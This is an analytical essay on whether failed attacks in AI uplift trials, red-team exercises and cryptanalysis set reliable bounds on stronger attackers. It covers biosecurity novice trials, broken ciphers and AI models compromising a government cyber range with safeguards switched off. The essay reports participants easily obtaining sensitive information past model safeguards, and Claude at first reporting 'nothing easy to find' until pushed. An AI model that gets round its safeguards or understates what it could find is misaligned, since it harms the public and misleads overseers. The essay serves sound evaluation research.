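Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years, and they accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices. They argue that people who rely on the barrier tend to treat the easy skills as if they were as difficult as the hard ones.

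As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. This supports their claim only in part, since most of those students had teachers to correct them. The Active Site trial is better evidence, because its participants had nobody to correct them. Experts had expected one task to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge, but 55 per cent of the control group succeeded at it, as did 69 per cent of the group with AI.

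The same trial also contains evidence for the other side. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, and 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if beginners need to see a technique more than read about it. Over the weeks, participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

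The harder skills may still be difficult for AI models too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and had them choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. Laboratories don't always make the best choice, so some of the agents' "wrong" choices may have been reasonable. But the agents read earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge they needed. An expert could often supply the hint but a novice usually couldn't, which is another reason experts might gain more from the same model.

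A study of ordinary research by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory (reported in Hall 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both accept that judgement developed over years is hard to replace and that routine technique can be learned. They disagree about which of these a dangerous project would need, and a trial on harmless tasks can't settle that.

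### When the model does better alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, which require no manual skill, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, worked on longer programming problems, each under only one of these conditions.

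Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the lower end is a large effect. But the ratio doesn't show how many more answers they got right, since the same ratio would raise an accuracy of 5 per cent to about 21 per cent and an accuracy of 20 per cent to about 83 per cent.

Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores understate what they could do with more time.

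The participants in the Active Site trial used models of about the same generation, but the effect was far smaller. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That probably explains most of the difference, but the scoring also differed. Novices can get full marks on a question by copying a model's answer, but they can't copy a finished experiment.

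Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without human help, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Suppose novices score 10 per cent without a model and 40 per cent with one, while the model alone scores 55 per cent. The measured uplift would be 30 points, but the novices could have gained 45 points by pasting in the questions and copying the model's answers.

An assisted novice is therefore a weak stand-in for an attacker who has the same model. The novice's score is still a lower bound on what that attacker could do, but a poor one, because the attacker can at least copy whatever the model produces. For work on a computer, a better lower bound is the higher of two scores, the assisted novice's and the model's own:

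$$t \ge \max(\text{assisted novice},\ \text{model alone})$$

This holds only if the attacker can use the model as the testers did. Safeguards might prevent that, although 89.6 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they wanted. It also doesn't help with laboratory work, which a language model can't do by itself.

Practice might bring the novices closer to the models' level, but more use alone isn't enough. In the Active Site trial, participants used anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens each, and on the one task where the researchers checked, heavier users did no better. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret pictures. A four-hour course had evidently not made them good at elicitation, so the trial measured the limits of the models and the users together.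 Small trials that Anthropic ran on its own models in 2025 did find notable uplift, and contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

There is less published evidence on human uplift in hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close AI assistance can bring a learner with no penetration-testing experience to the level of entrants in a national hacking challenge. It reports that AI made getting started easier and helped the learner choose a strategy faster, but its aim is education, and it is too small to give a general estimate. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which uses data from hacking competitions, says it remains unclear how much language models improve people's performance on security tasks.

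This gap may matter less than the one in biology. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network without human guidance. Anyone with that model, the same tools and the same access to a similar network could start such a run, so the model's result sets a lower bound on what a novice could do with it. A human trial could raise the bound if people catch mistakes the model makes.

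### One task and two models

If a trial takes a year to run and publish, few people still use the models it tested by the time the results appear. Participants in the Active Site trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. GovAI suggests running such trials every six months and notes that long studies don't fit companies' model release schedules. It also says that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

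METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a faster design in which every participant worked with AI. The researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

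This design avoids the problem Becker and colleagues had, because nobody has to give up AI to take part. Researchers can also give the same task to people using the next model and compare the results, provided the new participants are similar and the model's training data didn't include solutions. For a company about to release a model, comparing it with a public model may be more useful than comparing it with no AI.

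The 1.8-fold speed-up from Fable 5 is relative to Opus 4.6, whereas uplift is relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 speeds people up by a factor of $s$ over working without AI, Fable 5 speeds them up by $1.8 \times s$. As long as Opus 4.6 doesn't slow people down, $s$ is at least 1, so Fable 5's uplift is at least 1.8, apart from sampling error. This lower bound doesn't require a control group. Opus 4.6 probably doesn't slow people down on a programming task, but AI tools slowed METR's developers by 20 per cent in early 2025, and a novice in a laboratory could also be worse off with a bad adviser than with none.

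## How often have later or stronger attackers broken what earlier ones could not?

Most of the tests described so far lasted weeks or months, which is too short to show how well a null result holds up against better attackers. Cryptography has decades of records. Designers publish a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key, and other people attack it for years. Those who succeed usually publish the attack.

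Cryptographers have learned from this that their own failure to break a cipher proves little. Schneier wrote in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from an amateur to the best in the field, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", but that making one nobody else can break is much harder. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, complained in 1864 that everyone with a slight knowledge of codes believed he could invent a cipher "which nobody else can decipher".

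*Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who had no training in cryptography but wanted his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the second version in two days and then broke the third. The fourth version survived the 40 hours of attack the contract covered, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before, because he now had a written report that would reassure buyers about a cipher that might still be weak.

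### Attacks that somebody kept secret

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became an American national standard in 1977. A team at IBM had designed it with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. More than a decade later, Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that DES had withstood every published attack. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Their new technique, differential cryptanalysis, could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key.

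Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the other DES designers had known about the technique by 1974 and had built DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA they kept it secret, because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it. So for about 16 years, academic cryptographers' failure to find the attack was no sign that nobody had it.

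IBM hadn't explained its design choices, and many outsiders thought it might be hiding a deliberate weakness. By Coppersmith's account, it was hiding how the design resisted differential attacks. The best such attack published by 1994 needed the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which made it useless in practice. Ciphers whose designers didn't know about differential attacks were more vulnerable to them. In 1990 Sean Murphy used the technique against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

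Shamir then challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith stayed silent, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Outsiders can infer very little from his silence, since someone with a secret to keep might stay silent whether or not a stronger attack existed.

Flame, a spying program that security researchers discovered in 2012, did real damage with a secret attack. It spread using a forged Microsoft signature, which relied on a collision, meaning two different files with the same digital fingerprint, under an old fingerprinting method called MD5. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined it and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack. But academics had published their own collision attacks on MD5 years earlier, and these already set a lower bound on attackers' abilities high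 enough to justify abandoning MD5. Defenders who had abandoned it in response to the academic attacks would have been safe from Flame's stronger attack as well.

### Forty quadrillion years

RSA is a cipher that an attacker can break by splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In 1977 its inventors published a message protected by a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored RSA-129 and read the message, which they used as the title of their paper, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. They had about 600 volunteers and more than 1,600 machines, and the main computation took less than 220 days.

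Better ways to factor numbers explain most of this difference, and faster computers explain very little. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers in a billionth of a second, which was still hard to imagine building in 1994. By Atkins and colleagues' rough figures, their whole network had less than 1 per cent of that machine's power, and the machine could have done their job in under a day. Rivest may also have miscounted some zeros, but that would have made his estimate only ten times too high.

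His estimate was for "the best factoring algorithm known", so at most it was an upper bound on what people could do with the methods of 1977. The inventors dropped that condition when they predicted that nobody would ever recover the message. Atkins and colleagues were more careful about the larger 512-bit RSA numbers (about 155 digits) then in common use. They concluded that any organisation with a few million dollars and a few months could break them, which is a lower bound on what attackers could do. But they advised against firmly predicting how hard those numbers would be to factor, because the last such prediction had turned out so badly.

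### SIKE and HAWK

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so in 2016 the standards agency NIST began a public search for replacements. SIKE, one of the 69 entries NIST posted in 2017, got through more than four years of public review, and in 2022 NIST chose it for a fourth round. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks on it. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, reports that one attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version meant to be as strong as today's standard encryption. Researchers later broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

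HAWK was entered in a second NIST competition, which was only for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack. This took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

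The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For a small test version, it reduced the expected number of steps from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions are still impractical to break, and their designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main advantage was its efficiency, which larger keys would ruin. The designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), though Anthropic had told them about it in June.

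The earlier reviewers were not obviously weaker than Claude in any ordinary sense. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds no fundamentally new mathematics in Claude's attack on HAWK and thinks it came from applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Two cryptographers had got within what one of them now calls a modest step of the answer. The other, Ludo Pulles, was on the HAWK team, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

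Ducas also points out that a person reached similar results later the same week. This would be good evidence that people were about to find the attack anyway, unless that person had already heard about Claude's. Knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find, just as knowing that a bomb was possible helped the physicists at Livermore. Seeing which attempts came close is also much easier once somebody has the answer.

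### A limit that was almost right

Some computational problems resemble unbroken ciphers in that nobody has found a faster way to solve them. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes roughly $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers. Another is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, which takes roughly $n^3$ steps. After decades in which nobody lowered either exponent, researchers hypothesized that nobody could, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

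Both hypotheses turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered. If we ignore constant factors, the speed-up for 3SUM is

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008}$$

For a list of a billion numbers, that is about 1.7 per cent. The list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers before the new method was twice as fast, and there are only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. So the hypothesis was wrong about what is possible, but it is still a very good estimate of how fast anyone can solve 3SUM in practice. That could change, since others can now try to improve the method.

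Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches and failed because they were building on other algebraic identities. The identity that worked dates from 1981, and Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, built an algorithm on it in 1982.

Long failure can also discourage people from trying, so later years without a success are weaker evidence of security than earlier ones. Anthropic saw this happen when it asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Early runs ended with Claude reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After several messages urging it to look for new ideas, Claude found a way to attack a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack.

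### What a brainstorm could have foreseen

| Case | Who had failed | Who succeeded | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Academic cryptographers, until about 1990 | IBM's designers, by 1974 | Secret knowledge |
| Flame | Academic cryptographers, who had only other collision attacks | Flame's makers, by 2012 | Secret knowledge |
| RSA-129 | Factoring experts of 1977 | Volunteers, in 1994 | New mathematics, with some help from more computing |
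| SIKE | Reviewers, for over four years | Two academic teams, in 2022 | New mathematics |
| HAWK | Reviewers, for two years | Claude and one researcher, in 2026 | A thorough search through known mathematics |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Computer scientists, for decades | Claude, in 2026 | A new use of old mathematics |

Growth in computing power is the easiest of these causes to foresee. DES has $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 thousand trillion. Anyone in 1977 could have worked out that a machine testing a trillion keys a second would try them all in 20 hours, and then asked when somebody could afford one. By the end of the 1990s, purpose-built machines were finding DES keys in a few days.

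Brainstorming is also good at finding routes of attack that the designers didn't model. Schneier's July 1999 newsletter described attacks that use a device's timing, power consumption or radiation while it encrypts. A cipher's mathematical description includes none of these, so studying the mathematics would never reveal such an attack, but an electrical engineer who joined the discussion might quickly think of it. Programming errors are a more common route of this kind. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) notes that security failures often come from software problems that the specification doesn't show, and Claude had found such errors in several cryptographic libraries before it turned to HAWK.

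Secret knowledge is harder to plan for. A group in 1980 could easily have written down that the NSA knew an attack on DES that they didn't. In a sense this was true, but they couldn't have acted on it, because they still wouldn't have known which ciphers to avoid. If they had responded by replacing DES with a cipher whose designers had never heard of differential cryptanalysis, they would have been less safe.

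With new mathematics, people can sometimes foresee which scheme will be broken but not how. Ten weeks before the attack on HAWK became public, the report behind NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named the "relatively novel security assumptions" of HAWK and SQIsign, another candidate, as a primary challenge for both. This was a good warning because it picked out only two of the nine remaining candidates, and one of them was soon broken. An earlier warning was much less useful because Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, asked for more study of HAWK and of at least seven of the other 13 candidates they kept.

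None of these lists would have contained the attack itself. At best, a brainstorm could have produced a rough ranking of which designs to distrust, and that would still help someone choosing between them.

### Counting the survivors

These cases are all included because someone broke what others had failed to break, so they can't show how often this happens, just as a list of plane crashes can't show how dangerous flying is. People remember that SIKE was broken, but hardly anyone writes about a cipher that remains unbroken for another year.

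A fairer count requires a group of designs that somebody picked before knowing whether they would be broken. Bernstein took the 69 entries that NIST posted in 2017 and checked which had a publicly known break by November 2023. He counted an entry as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

| Group | Entries | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
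| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

When attackers have tried and failed to break a design, that is fairly good evidence that later attackers will fail too. In the first round, which lasted a little over a year, attackers broke 21 of the 69 entries, or 30 per cent. Over nearly five more years they broke another 12 of the remaining 48, or about 6 per cent a year. A design that had survived the first round was therefore much safer than a new one. But if that 6 per cent rate continued, about 70 per cent of the survivors would be broken within 20 years, which is far too many for designs that have to protect secrets for decades. The rate would probably keep dropping as the weaker designs were eliminated.

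NIST's choices did worse than the entries it dropped, and Bernstein, a persistent critic of NIST, calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than one time in a hundred. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may tend to be weaker. He also raises the possibility that NIST's choice drew more attackers to the chosen designs, in which case the 10 per cent figure for the dropped ones partly reflects a lack of interest. His calculation treats the breaks as independent, although a single line of work broke four similar entries at once.

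These rates apply to new designs in a competition, many of them experimental. They exclude software errors and attacks on devices, and they count only published breaks. As DES showed, a stronger attacker may know others. It is also uncertain whether competitions produce safer ciphers than other ways of choosing. Bernstein (2024) recalls many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition, but he is relying on memory and says that systematic studies are surprisingly hard to find.

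Some designs have lasted much longer. AES has been a standard since 2001, and no published attack comes close to breaking it in full. Alagic and colleagues call the signature scheme UOV the "oldest unbroken" one of its type after 25 years of study, although an attack slightly weakened some versions. Green suggests that ciphers like AES last because their designers can make them as messy as they like. RSA, SIKE and HAWK are public-key schemes, which let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They need a neat mathematical structure that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse, and attackers can try to exploit that structure. He thinks too few people have studied these structures, even the old ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

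### Room to spare

Good designers leave a safety margin because they expect attacks to improve. AES with a 128-bit key uses 10 rounds, and Claude's improved attack works on 7. That attack also needs the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. RSA's inventors similarly set their public challenge at 129 digits but recommended 200 for real use, according to doc.surf's *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. The people who recovered the message in 1994 therefore proved the prediction wrong but didn't threaten anyone who had followed the recommendation.

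HAWK's designers left a smaller security margin to make the scheme as efficient as possible. Ducas now says they went "one step too far" compared with the methods that NIST has standardized.

A security margin helps only when a better attack reduces the work needed by a limited amount. More rounds or longer keys can offset an 800-fold speed-up, and could even have offset the attack on HAWK, though they would have made the scheme less efficient. They wouldn't have saved SIKE, whose larger version was broken in seconds. NIST therefore tries to keep designs that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery is less likely to break them all.

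The size of a security margin is also hard to know. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking its smallest version, which NIST has since standardized along with the larger ones, would take $2^{151}$ basic operations, which is $2^8$, or 256, times the target of $2^{143}$. But they said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, in either direction, so the true number might be well below the target.

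Adding a much larger security margin everywhere can make products less secure if developers respond by using something weaker, or nothing at all. Bernstein describes a hash function (a method of fingerprinting files) that had to meet a uselessly high security target. This made it considerably larger and slower than necessary, which slowed its adoption.

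## Have AI models found attacks that their human testers had not foreseen?

In 2026, AI models attacked several systems that human experts had already searched for weaknesses, including HAWK. These attacks were a fairly direct test of the inference, with people as the weaker attackers. The most deliberate test used a new cyber range, which AISI built without leaving a way in.

### Zero Energy

The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with an outside security firm, SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6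 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that its builders worked out how an attacker might get in and designed against it. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it planted none this time.

AISI tried three OpenAI models on the range:

| | Released in 2026 | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
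|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

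Twelve runs is a small sample, but success in all twelve is still strong evidence of a high success rate. A model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

The human experts' design review was in effect a null result, and two models overturned it the first time anyone used the range. But it is harder to tell how much the experts had missed because a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would. The mistake wasn't part of the design the experts had reviewed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much the foothold mattered.

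The trial also had no human attackers. Some news coverage contrasted the model's five hours with the five months people had needed, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. A good team of penetration testers might have got in too. The models found routes the builders hadn't put there, but the trial doesn't show that people couldn't have found them.

The result has other limits as evidence about real companies. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into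 any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, though it expects defenders could usually detect the attack.

AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". They do seem to be a lower bound, but only on what these models can do with their safeguards off, starting from a foothold, against an unmonitored network.

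### Why GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor guide to the next model

The model that OpenAI released in September got in on every completed run. If AISI had finished the range in August, it could have reported that OpenAI's newest model failed every time, and a reader might have concluded that networks like Zero Energy were safe from AI for a year or two.

Part of the trouble is that a pass-or-fail score hides how close a model came. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and the attack fails if any one of them does. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting through each:

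| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model with an 80 per cent chance of completing each step would fail twelve runs in a row 87 times out of 100, so it would look incapable of the attack even though it completes most steps it tries. A successor with a 99 per cent chance would succeed in most runs, although it is only about a quarter more likely to complete any given step. In real attacks, a model can retry a failed step or find a way round it, but modest gains at each step can still produce a sudden jump in the final score.

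Sol showed signs of being close. The Decoder reports that it nearly completed AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for hacking ability, also compares the two models on the company's own tests. One set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
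| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks from start to finish) | 27% | 59% |

Sol could already complete more than a quarter of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, which is a much better warning than its record on Zero Energy. Even so, nobody could have used these figures to predict a change from no attempts succeeding to every attempt succeeding. Sol also did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that the labels didn't match what was difficult for the model and would have been a poor guide to where it would start to fail.

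Neither model solved an Elite challenge. After what happened with Zero Energy, it would be unwise to assume that the next model won't either.

Sol's failures don't set an upper bound even on what Sol could do, since AISI notes that it might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol had twelve runs, as the other models did, failing all of them would put its success rate below about 22 per cent, but only for runs set up the same way.

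### Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws people had missed

Zero Energy is one artificial network, but Claude Mythos Preview provides evidence from real software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence up to June. An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, meaning turn it into a working attack, and the review separates these two steps.

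Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal, and Epoch AI thinks they were partly right, because some of the published scores came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Several of the older tests were also too easy to separate the two.

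The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI knew of no good public test that wasn't already too easy, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the programme, and organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even with a tool that is no better than the last one. It isn't possible to tell from the count alone whether the rise came from a better tool or more searching.

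Mythos Preview found subtle flaws that had survived for many years in heavily tested software. These are probably the best examples of human testers missing something real, since many people had had the chance to find them. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, the flaws weren't beyond weaker models, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, as ARTEMIS's success with hints suggested.

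Mythos Preview found only one flaw, of low severity, in curl, whose code people have examined more thoroughly than almost any other. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found everything else that Mythos Preview could have found there. That may be right, but the five vulnerabilities from November's scan suggest that several flaws remained, though some of the five may have been in newer code.

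Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model was as good as elite human security researchers but had not found any entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Both companies were Anthropic's partners in the programme, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks it was describing, so their praise calls for some caution. Mozilla's remark about new classes of flaw is more believable because, as a partner, it had little reason to play the model down.

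Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview may be better at this mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal, because people have to check every report.

### New kinds of attack, or known kinds at a lower price

An attack can be unforeseen in two ways. A model might invent a kind of attack that no human expert had thought of, just as academic cryptographers had not thought of differential cryptanalysis before 1990. Or it might find a new example of a familiar kind, such as a programming error of a type that textbooks describe. Human testers would have known to look for that type of error, but not where to find this one.

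If models invent new kinds of attack, the owner of the network with 100 machines has to worry about D and E, which the red team never imagined. If models only make known attacks cheaper, the red team's figure of 40 machines for attack C may be about right, but a criminal can now run C against a thousand similar networks and capture 40,000 machines.

So far, most of the evidence supports the second picture. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that the danger is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne worries that attackers can now find and exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a scale that nobody could manage before. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited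 are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were using software that other people had written for red teams, often with cheap open models.

The models also seem to have relied mostly on known methods. Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. According to Matthew Green, even the attack on HAWK was built from well-known mathematical tools.

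However, real incidents are a biased sample. An attacker who can get in with an exposed password has no reason to use a cleverer method, and one with a new method has good reason to save it for a valuable target, as Flame's makers did. The NCSC's observations therefore show what attackers currently need, and are only a lower bound on how inventive the models could be against a target with no easy way in.

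Zero Energy was closer to such a target, and the models behaved differently there. AISI says both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

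This is the best evidence that models can do more than repeat known attacks, but "novel" is used loosely here. AISI compared the models with earlier ones in its own ranges, not with everything human hackers have done. A strategy can be new for a particular network even if an expert would recognise every part of it.

Human testers can know about every flaw in a system and still not foresee an attack that combines them. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that Mythos Preview could link several minor flaws into one serious attack. A system with 30 minor flaws has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, but a human team can't check them all, and it will usually rank each flaw separately and leave the minor ones for later.

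Cheaper attacks can also do harm even if the model invents nothing new. Suppose a criminal expects to take $1,000 from a small firm. Hiring a skilled person for two weeks to break in would cost more than that, so the firm wasn't worth attacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt. At that price, the attack would be profitable even if it worked only one time in five. The $168 covers only the use of the model, and the criminal would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

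Open models have no company guarding against their misuse, and they are catching up. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that a long run on one of AISI's ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that did about as well on The Last Ones. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to roughly match today's best models during 2027.

A red team that lists the known kinds of attack will cover most of what attackers have done with AI so far. The list is much less useful for estimating how many attacks there will be or predicting which small, familiar flaws will matter.

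### How the forecasts did

Besides Zero Energy, AISI was also surprised by how quickly models improved at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that projection too.

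If models can complete one-hour tasks today, a doubling time of 8 months implies that they will complete tasks of about 2.8 hours a year from now, while a doubling time of 4.7 months implies about 5.9 hours. A defender who had planned around the 8-month estimate would have been far behind before either of the newer models appeared.

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on biological risk when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions. They typically put this years in the future, although a model had already done it. Their error was partly about the present, and showing them a test result could have corrected it. This is a bad sign for any brainstorm about what models might do, because the participants may not know what models can already do.

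Experts sometimes guess too high as well. Forecasters surveyed about Active Site's laboratory trial greatly overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help them. Those forecasts were about beginners' hands-on work, whereas the forecasts that proved too low were about models' test scores. Raising every forecast to correct for the low ones would have made the forecasts about the trial even less accurate.

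## How often have defenders overstated what attackers could do?

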